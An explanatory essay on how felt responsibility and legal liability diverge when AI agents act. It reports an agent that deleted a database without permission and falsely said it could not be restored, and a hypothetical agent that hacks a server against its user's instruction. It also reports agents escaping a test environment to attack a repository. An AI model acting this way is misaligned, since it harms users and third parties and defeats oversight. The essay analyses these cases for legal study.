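# Felt responsibility and legal liability for decisions made with autonomous AI agents

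## What is the difference between feeling responsible and being liable?

Felt responsibility is a person's own judgment that they are answerable for an outcome. Legal liability is exposure to damages, penalties or other sanctions that the law imposes. The two mostly coincide when a clerk writes to a customer and gets the refund wrong, because the clerk knows whose mistake it was and a court can easily trace the letter to the clerk and the clerk's employer. They are more likely to diverge when the clerk hands the letters to an AI agent, a system that uses tools, such as an email account or a customer database, to pursue a goal over several steps without a human approving each one. The clerk may blame the agent for a wrong refund, but AI systems are not legal persons, so a court has to find a human or an organisation behind the agent.

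### From answering to acting

A chatbot answers a prompt and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, while an agent takes that next step itself. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* describes systems that can manage a whole decision process across a company's departments. In retail, agents could rebook deliveries or place grocery orders with little prompting, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots*. A chatbot and an agent may use the same software, but the business gives the agent permission to do more. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* distinguishes an agent that may suggest a reply from one that may send it. A system that safely spots a discrepancy in an invoice may still be unfit to change the supplier's payment details.

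Chatbots also cause legal trouble. In Australia, for example, a retailer is responsible under consumer law for what its chatbot tells shoppers about refunds. But a person can question a chatbot's answer before relying on it, and may not get that chance before an agent acts. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, described how a coding tool from the company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion. The case appears in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), where Devvret Rishi, who manages AI products at the security company Rubrik, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo, a category that includes emails already delivered to customers.

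### The refund emails

An employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, and thousands of service requests followed. The system sent at least 50 messages a minute on average, so it is very unlikely that a person read and approved each one.

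Leeron Walter, a vice-president at the software company Teramind, told this story to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays it. Walter is the only source and does not name the retailer. Teramind also has a commercial interest in such stories, because it sells software that records what AI agents do inside companies. The account does not include how the system worked, what the employee felt afterwards or whether any customer made a claim. The case is still a useful example, provided that anything added to it is clearly identified as supposition.

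Four parties matter in a case like this:

- The developer is the organisation that built the model or the agent.
- The deployer puts the agent to use in its own activity; here that is the retailer.
- The supervisor instructs the agent, approves its actions or reviews its work, which makes the employee who wrote the instructions a supervisor, even if nobody used that title.
- The person harmed is the customer who believed that a refund was coming, or that an order was gone.

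One person can fill two of these roles. For example, a sole trader might both deploy an agent and oversee it. The harm can also fall on the deployer, as when a seller stands to lose money from a pricing mistake. Walter told Bloomberg about a consumer electronics company where a mistaken prompt listed a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered before the company fixed it.

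The parties have unequal control. A developer shapes how the model tends to behave but may never see the retailer's instructions. The retailer decides what the agent can access. The employee may be able to fix little more than a sentence in a prompt.

### Who is responsible, and for what?

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) analyse the three parts of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence may be an output of the system, a human decision or omission, or a consequence in the world. They distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

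An actor has **causal responsibility** for an outcome if it was a cause of that outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose that the faulty instruction, the system's access to live customer email and the lack of a cap on volume were together enough to produce the 18,000 messages, but no two of them would have been enough. Then whoever wrote the instruction, whoever granted the access and whoever left out the cap were all causes, as was the AI system. Causal responsibility can also be a matter of how much a person's conduct contributed, which this yes-or-no test does not measure.

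**Role-responsibility** covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The employee's job might include trying the instructions on ten test addresses before switching the system on. An AI agent can have tasks in this sense but no moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues add that a role is fair to impose only if it is clear, suited to its context, feasible and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Requiring one employee to read 50 outgoing messages a minute, for example, would be unfair because it isn't feasible.

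**Moral responsibility** has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, an outcome is attributable to a person who caused it, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That person owes an explanation. The stronger form, blame, also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care that others could reasonably expect. An employee who knew that an instruction was ambiguous and ran it anyway would be open to blame. An employee whose sound instruction went wrong after an unannounced change to the model probably would not be. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, which is the usual view among philosophers, though a few dissent.

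**Legal liability** applies only to natural or legal persons, meaning people and bodies such as companies. For example, a customer who relied on a false refund message when spending money might seek compensation from the retailer. The conditions for liability differ between branches of law. An employer can also be liable for a wrong its employee committed, which lawyers call vicarious liability.

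None of the first three senses is enough by itself to make a person liable. For this reason, Porter and colleagues object to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, under which ethical responsibility and liability should "always" be attributable to AI actors according to their role. They read this as meaning that holding a role is enough for guilt, even though a system can cause harm in an unforeseen situation when everyone involved has done their job properly.

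The distinctions also help reconcile conflicting advice that companies now receive. National Law Review advises employers to make clear that responsibility for an agent's mistakes falls on the employee who deployed it for the task. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that the organisation must own accountability for how it uses an agent. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, told the same publication that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." These statements largely answer different questions. National Law Review's advice concerns role-responsibility inside the firm, specifically who has to verify the output. An employer can write that into a staff policy, but the policy does not bind the 18,000 customers, who never agreed to it. Caviston is talking about the firm's position towards its software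 vendor and the outside world. Wilczek is talking about responsibility for different occurrences. In her view, an executive answers for the design of the agent's role, and a reviewer answers for the one decision they were really able to make.

### What goes on in the supervisor's head

Felt responsibility is a fact about a person's mind, so it is not one of Porter and colleagues' four senses of responsibility. The feeling can be mistaken. The employee at the retailer might think "I did this to those customers" and be right about having caused it, or wrong if the fault lay in the software.

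Felt responsibility differs from **felt accountability**, a person's expectation that they will have to explain a decision and may face reward or punishment for it. An employee can dread a meeting about the refund emails while privately blaming the vendor. Felt responsibility also differs from the **sense of agency**, the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. A person has that experience when they type a letter and press "send", but may have almost none of it when they wake up to find that an AI agent sent 18,000 emails overnight. They may still accept that the outcome is theirs.

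A survey of IT executives illustrates that felt accountability may have little to do with control. In May 2026 the research firm Censuswide questioned 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large US organisations. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA que não controlam* (2026) reports that three in four believed IT leadership would have to answer if an agent broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would lose their own job after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. Workato, which sells a platform for controlling corporate AI, commissioned the survey, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. The executives were also predicting whom others would blame, rather than admitting fault themselves.

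Some evidence also suggests that people can say they accept responsibility without being ready to act on it. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Respondents overall said that they accepted responsibility when operating such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. The article concludes that many users may feel encouraged to shun the responsibility to intervene. That goes further than the finding, which concerns stated intentions, and the lack of a significant link between two answers does not show that people shun responsibility. The finding is still a reason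 not to treat a driver's stated acceptance of responsibility as proof that they are watching the road.

The same article borrows from the German philosopher Hans Jonas the idea of a sense of responsibility that comes before acting, as critical thought about what one's actions may do to others. This matters for supervision because a test run before the emails went out might have helped the customers, while remorse afterwards helps them very little. The article uses some terms differently from Porter and colleagues. What it calls moral responsibility, after Jonas, involves punishment as in criminal law, which Porter and colleagues would call liability.

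### Where the two come apart

A person can feel responsible, be liable, both, or neither. The retailer's story can illustrate each case, with invented facts where Walter's account omits details.

| | Liable | Not liable |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels responsible** | The employee skipped a required test, a court finds negligence, and the employee agrees that the error was theirs. | The employee was told to watch the system but could not change or stop it, owes the customers nothing, and takes the error to heart. |
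| **Does not feel responsible** | The employee skipped the same test and is liable for it, but thinks that the bot sent the emails. | A shop assistant in another department never touched the system and gives it no thought. |

An employee who is liable but does not feel responsible may check the bot's work too little. Liability arises after the harm, but checking has to happen before it, so the threat of a lawsuit can improve supervision only through what the supervisor expects or cares about in advance. Someone who regards the emails as the bot's work has less reason to spend an afternoon testing the instructions. Fear of the boss can partly make up for this, since people can feel accountable without feeling that the outcome is their own.

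The problem grows when the liable party is a company. The retailer can owe money, but only the individuals who work there can feel responsible. If the employee and the risk team each think the other is watching the agent, nobody may check it, and the retailer can end up paying for the mistake. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her co-authors use the term "accountability wedge" for the difference between the party that people perceive as responsible and the party they can actually hold responsible. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports an experiment by Wiles's team which indicates that putting agents on the organisation chart can change who takes responsibility.

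Feeling responsible without being liable is often not a problem. If the retailer compensates its customers and the employee who wrote the bad instruction still feels responsible, the employer should want that kind of person in charge of an agent. The feeling becomes a problem when the person had no control. An employee who could neither rewrite the instructions nor switch the system off may accept blame that belongs to whoever gave the agent unlimited access to customer email, and colleagues may gladly let them. Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This is unfair to that person, and it leaves the real fault in place to affect later emails.

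The shop assistant can truthfully claim innocence. But if every person and firm connected with the agent could do the same, a misled customer would have nobody to hold responsible. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and others doubt that it ever occurs.

The law can assign liability questionably, so a person's sense of responsibility is not necessarily wrong when it doesn't match their liability. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A court later sentenced the safety driver for endangerment, while Uber settled with the victim's family out of court and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that she alone carried liability, which drew attention away from failures higher up, including a poor safety culture and too few safeguards in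 the vehicle. "Alone" is a little strong, since the settlement presumably cost Uber money, but only the driver received a criminal sentence.

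## Who is legally liable when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claim over something it did has to name a human or an organisation. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a Washington panel in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports the discussion.

It is harder to say which company is liable and on what legal ground. A claimant may be able to argue negligence, an employer's liability for its staff, a defective product, a broken contract or unauthorised access to a computer. Several of these claims depend on what a person knew, intended or could have foreseen, which is hard to show when an agent does something nobody asked for.

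### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling concerns an airline chatbot and a dispute over about 800 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page stating this rule, but an Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

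Moffatt claimed $880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

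Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never explained this argument, and the case's famous phrase, "separate legal entity", is Rivers's paraphrase of it. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed Air Canada from liability for what its human staff tell customers. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in a few sentences, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the company was responsible for everything on that website, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

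The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline either, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but did not submit them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The case is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided it on written submissions, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without evidence of how it was tested. A company that could prove careful testing might do better. The chatbot also only supplied information, and Moffatt bought the tickets. Still, Rivers did not have to identify a careless employee, because he held the airline liable for its own lack of care. A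 customer who spent money relying on one of the 18,000 false refund and cancellation emails could make the same argument against the retailer.

### Negligence, and an agent that broke into a server

Negligence is the obvious claim for someone who has no contract with whoever built or ran the agent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused them a loss that was not too remote. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies these elements to an invented case. The paper reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

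In the hypothetical case, Company Y offers a personal assistant agent that operates a computer. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and they hold users responsible for what it does. A user, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document that contains her card details and is hosted by a cloud provider, Z. She instructs the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action.

One day Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the data. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's reasoning text, the hack was serious enough to need Alice's permission, but she was asleep and the class might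 soon be full.

**Duty.** Any of the firms could have foreseen, in a general way, that its carelessness could hurt people like these. Singapore law also requires proximity, a close and direct enough relationship between the two sides. Company Y had no relationship with Z's customers, and a duty to them would almost be a duty to the whole world. On the other hand, firms that release agents intend people to use them on a large scale, and the public already expects software makers to fix security holes.

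**Breach.** The group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controls | Precautions it could reasonably take |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety testing and limits on the model's output | Train the model to follow instructions and to avoid illegal acts; disclose the weaknesses that remain |
| Maker of the browser tool | The tool's code and access limits | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
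| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval steps | Test whether the agent obeys instructions; build in human approval; disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions and her monitoring | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; perhaps watch it work |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Meet the industry's security standard, as the example assumes it did |

Alice would probably have to meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Members of the group doubted that this standard could require constant monitoring, which would be a heavy burden and would defeat the purpose of an agent that books classes at midnight.

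**Causation.** The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt, and a claimant would struggle to separate them. The agent's reasoning text seems to help Alice, since an agent that disregarded one clear instruction would probably have disregarded a better one. But a model produces this text the same way it produces other output, and the text may misstate what led to the action. Some members of the group thought courts could manage the problem of causation, as they do in other cases where several parties share fault. Others thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to tell what went wrong inside a machine-learning system, partly because nobody can say how much training data is enough.

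**Foreseeability.** A claim can still succeed when an agent acts unexpectedly, because the defendant has to foresee only the type of harm, not how it comes about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses. By the same reasoning, the retailer could foresee that a bulk-email system might send customers false information, even if it could not foresee how the software would produce it.

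Alice's case is harder because hacking a server goes far beyond booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone involved has foreseen that an agent may do something unexpected and has accepted the risk. But foreseeing that something may go wrong is not the same as foreseeing a type of harm, and if the first were enough, a defendant would be liable for any harm at all.

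If the developer, Company Y and Alice all took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and the people whose documents became public.

### California's bar on one defence

In California, defendants may not argue that an AI autonomously caused the harm alleged by the plaintiff. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers both developers and deployers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, effective 1 January 2026.

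The statute removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of negligence, or of whatever else they allege. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If Alice's case came up in California, Company Y could not argue that it wasn't responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected a booking assistant to break into a server. These arguments rely on much the same facts, and judges will have to distinguish them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. In Moffatt, Rivers rejected an argument similar to the prohibited one without relying on a statute.

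Without that excuse, defendants can still blame each other. A developer can blame the permissions that the deployer gave the agent, and the deployer can blame the model. Colorado's 2026 rule on the relative fault of developers and deployers addresses this dispute. Where liability follows relative fault, each party is responsible for its own share.

### The firm and its employee

To hold an employer vicariously liable, a claimant must prove that someone committed a wrong, that this person was the employer's employee, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with their work. The claimant does not have to show that the employer itself did anything wrong. The refund emails could easily meet this test. If the employee wrote the faulty instruction carelessly, and the carelessness was a legal wrong against the customers, the retailer would be liable. The use of an AI system would make no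 more difference than the use of mail-merge software.

If an employee gives an AI agent a sound instruction and the agent departs from it, no employee has committed a wrong, so the employer is not vicariously liable unless a court treats the agent itself like an employee. A decent argument for doing so is that a retailer is liable for the careless mistakes of a clerk it employs to write refund letters, and it should not escape that liability by replacing the clerk with software that it chose, configured and profits from.

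However, the analogy fails in two places. First, an AI agent owes no duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its deployer would be liable. Before finding that an agent had fallen short, a court would have to invent a standard of care for software, based on how a "reasonable agent" would act. Second, the limit on an employer's liability is hard to apply to AI agents. An employer can often avoid liability for what an employee does on a private errand, but an AI agent has no private errands. Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers to complete the task she had set, though she would surely have forbidden that method.

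An AI agent is not an "agent" under the law of agency, which uses the word for a legal person with authority to act for somebody else. IMDA's group briefly considered whether similar rules could bind a deployer that had authorised an AI agent's actions, then turned to contract and negligence. According to the group's paper, a court can look to the intention of the person who instructed the AI agent as long as it follows those instructions, but once it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act.

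Vicarious liability adds the employer as a defendant without releasing the employee. In common-law countries an employee who negligently injures someone can be personally liable, although claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money. The employee behind the refund emails is less exposed, because customers who lost only money might struggle to show that the employee personally owed them a duty of care.

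The retailer can also be liable when no employee is, for instance because the company as a whole never limited how many emails the system could send. Criminal law can instead hold an individual liable but not the company, as it did with Uber's safety driver.

### Is an unexpected action a defect?

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant doesn't have to show what the developer should have foreseen, but does have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. For an AI agent, this means showing that its behaviour was a defect. A booking assistant that hacks a cloud provider is plainly less safe than people are entitled to expect, but an email agent that carries out a badly worded instruction is probably working as its maker intended.

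It can also be unclear whether an agent is a product. According to Keith, Rieke told the Washington panel that product claims could apply if an AI system qualifies as a product and is defective or carries inadequate warnings. A US bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow contexts and do not cover losses from AI.

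The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. IMDA notes that the directive covers defective AI systems that firms place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it exists. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

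That would be a strong answer to the problem of unexpected actions if the directive covered more kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim, so Z, a company, could not. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for purely financial loss. The retailer's misled customers would therefore get nothing under the directive. The people whose documents Alice's agent exposed would probably get nothing either, because their files were leaked but not destroyed or corrupted.

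### Promises and bargains

Someone suing for breach of contract has to prove an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss of a kind the parties could reasonably have contemplated, but often does not have to prove carelessness. If a retailer promises delivery by Friday and its AI agent cancels the order for no good reason, the retailer has normally broken its promise, however surprising the cancellation was. For a customer with a clear promise, contract may be the easiest claim to prove.

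A contract generally helps only the parties to it. Alice has an agreement with Company Y, but the people whose documents leaked do not. Its terms can also shift risk to the weaker party, as Company Y's do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider's commercial terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Singapore and some other jurisdictions restrict such disclaimers by statute.

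A different problem arises when an agent makes a bad deal and its owner wants to cancel it. IMDA discusses a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about the mistake, but in this case two programs made the trades with no human watching.

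The majority of the court looked at what the programmer of the winning algorithm knew when writing it. The programmer knew of no mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognised a gross error.

The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its author has in a sense already made each decision. An AI agent may make a choice that neither its programmer nor its user considered, and under this test its owner could too easily disown the agent's deals. The minority's test does not depend on anyone's past state of mind, but it leaves traders less certain about which deals will be upheld.

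The electronics company that mistakenly offered an 85% discount could face this question. If the 700 or so buyers had placed the orders themselves, a court could ask what they thought when they saw the price. But if their shopping agents had placed the orders while they slept, the court would have to choose a test.

### Who "accesses" a website?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. A claimant has to prove that it was the defendant who accessed the computer and that the defendant lacked permission, and both points are open to argument when an AI agent is involved.

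Amazon brought such a claim against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, holding that access without Amazon's authorisation was probably unlawful even if the account holders had agreed.

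The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The users were accessing Amazon from their own computers using this tool, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals, and US courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

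The ruling addresses only the meaning of "access" on these facts, at a preliminary stage. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by the full court, according to FindLaw.

The decision also creates a risk for people who send agents to websites, because a user who is considered to be the one accessing a site may lack permission to do so. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds in a comment on McCarthy's article that courts may now look closely at how much a software provider helps its users. Past some point that nobody has yet defined, the provider would itself be accessing the site.

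The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends on a user having given an instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets, without any user requesting or approving it. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was presumably the one using it. But criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind, and participants in the October panel warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent did something unlawful.

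A negligence claim looks more promising on these facts. It would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated the environment properly, monitored the agents and reacted quickly enough. The incident also makes foreseeability easier to prove in future cases, since a developer can no longer plausibly say that nobody could have imagined such an attack.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill aimed at cases like this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. The federal attorney general and state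 attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

The rule for developers resembles negligence, but it helpfully depends on knowledge of the agent's capabilities rather than of the particular attack. The rule for operators is odder because, in MeriTalk's summary, the agent itself acts "recklessly", and a court would have to work out what that means for software. On 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright still described the measure as a bill that might pass.

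### Proposals for reform

Most lawyers in IMDA's group thought existing common law could handle many cases involving agents. The main gap is accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and reformers disagree about who should pay for them.

One proposal would base liability for AI agents on the law on animals. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, no matter how carefully they confined it. The keeper of a dog traditionally faced this strict liability only if they already knew that the particular dog was dangerous. The comparison is appealing because animals, like AI agents, act without orders and have no legal duties. But it doesn't settle which of the two rules should apply to AI agents.

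IMDA's group similarly disagreed about *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water burst from a landowner's reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The landowner was liable without proof of negligence. Some members thought that an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, while others did not want to class agents as "dangerous things".

A tiger also usually has one keeper, whereas the developer, the deployer and the user each control part of what an agent does. The group discussed letting a victim claim the full amount from any one firm in a defined set, and that firm could then recover shares from the others. Critics feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, because harm from agents can spread widely. They also argued that strict liability treats a firm that invested in safeguards no better than one that did not. That objection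 is weakened by the fact that a firm with good safeguards should have fewer accidents to pay for. Capping damages, or limiting the rule to high-risk uses or to consumers, would address part of the concern about open-ended liability.

Limited legal personhood would make the agent a legal person for some purposes, a little like a company, and victims could claim against assets or an insurance policy held in its name. They would at least know whom to sue. But the money would still have to come from a human or a firm, and lawmakers could require deployers to carry insurance without creating a new kind of person. A deployer could also give the agent almost no assets and then direct victims to it, which would revive the defence that failed in Moffatt. And a penalty against the agent would give its human supervisors no reason to be careful unless someone other than the agent bore the cost.

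A third idea is to trace culpability through each step of the agent's operation. For the refund emails, an investigator would ask who wrote the instruction, who gave the system access to live customers, who decided that no approval was necessary and who could have stopped the emails in the first hour. Liability would fall on the people or firms that could have prevented the harm, which is roughly how IMDA's group analysed breach in Alice's case. This is fairer to a supervisor with little control than blaming whoever was closest to the harm.

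It is also slow and expensive, and it depends on records that the victim seldom has. A developer may refuse to hand over its code, and an agent's account of its reasoning is not reliable evidence. If every step was reasonable, the victim is no better off than under negligence.

Members of IMDA's group suggested several ways to ease the burden of proof, including duties to keep records, presumptions in favour of claimants and quicker forums for consumer disputes. For someone with a claim the size of Moffatt's $650.88, these measures might matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability, because few people would pay an expert to reconstruct an agent's behaviour to recover that amount.

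## Does delegating to a machine weaken the sense of having acted?

A court can hold the retailer liable for the refund emails without asking how it felt for the employee to start the system. Psychologists study the feeling of having acted, which they call the sense of agency. In most of their experiments, people feel less of it when a machine does more of the work or when somebody else could have acted instead. The drop is sometimes small, and the machines were mostly autopilots and toy robots. Economists have studied whether people use a go-between because it makes a selfish or dishonest act easier to live with.

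### Measuring a feeling

The simplest way to measure sense of agency is to ask people to rate it. A participant presses a key, something happens, and the participant rates how much control they felt, for instance from 1 to 8. Ratings are easy to interpret, but people may report what they know instead of what they felt. Someone who has just watched an autopilot turn a plane knows that they did not cause the turn and will say so.

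When people act voluntarily, the interval between the action and its effect seems shorter to them than the same interval after a similar movement they did not intend. Researchers use this effect, called intentional binding, to measure the sense of agency without asking about it directly. A researcher can have participants press a button, show them a message after a fixed delay, and ask how long the delay lasted. If the delay is always 1.5 seconds, and participants guess 1.2 seconds on average when they chose the action and 1.4 when they did not, the researcher would read the shorter guess as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants have little reason to connect a guess about time with a question about control, so it is harder for them to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

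Psychologists dispute whether binding measures agency. Sceptics argue that any two events seem closer together in time once a person believes that one caused the other, and that a person's own action is only one kind of cause. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, used a binding task with a humanoid robot and found the effect for the robot's actions too. They call this a "vicarious" sense of agency, but a sceptic could say that it shows binding without any action by the person. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, treats binding as a measure of agency but also interprets weaker binding as a weaker perception of cause and effect, which is partly consistent with the sceptics' argument.

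In an experiment in *Only giving orders?*, participants gave longer time estimates when another participant had ordered them to act than when they had chosen freely. This is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the participants' actions caused the outcome in both cases, so a measure of causation alone should not have changed. But an order may also change how tense or attentive a person is, and both can distort judgments of time.

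Binding is probably best treated as evidence of how closely a person connects an action with its effect. It can't show whether they think they should answer for it. A soldier might feel detached from a shot fired under orders and still feel guilty about it for years. Binding and ratings can also give different results without either being wrong, since *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) associates binding with a feeling of authorship and ratings with a feeling of control.

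### Handing over control

The best-known experiment on automation used a flight simulator. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) recruited 13 people at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. On each trial, another aircraft appeared on the flight path. The computer always detected the conflict, and the remaining tasks were choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it.

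At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the level after that, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. Participants did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

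Participants' time estimates grew longer and their ratings fell with every increase in automation. The level of automation accounted for 69% of the variation in time estimates and 79% of the variation in ratings, excluding variation that the analysis attributed to other sources.

The comparison among the three lower levels matters most for people who supervise AI agents. Participants pressed the same button and waited through the same delays at each of these levels, but the interval seemed longer when the computer had already chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also set the heading. The feeling of having acted apparently depends on the work before the final press. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on a plan that an agent wrote is in a similar position, and the click may not feel like much of an act, though how much it contributes to the outcome is a separate question.

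The results at the highest level of automation are harder to interpret. Participants did not press anything at that level, so they timed the delay from a green light and a sound. Their longer estimates may partly reflect this different starting signal. Automation made no significant difference when the delay was 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs only within a time window that varies with the task, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

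They also report a strong average correlation, −0.84, between each participant's time estimates and ratings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation uses four points, one per level of automation, and almost any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly.

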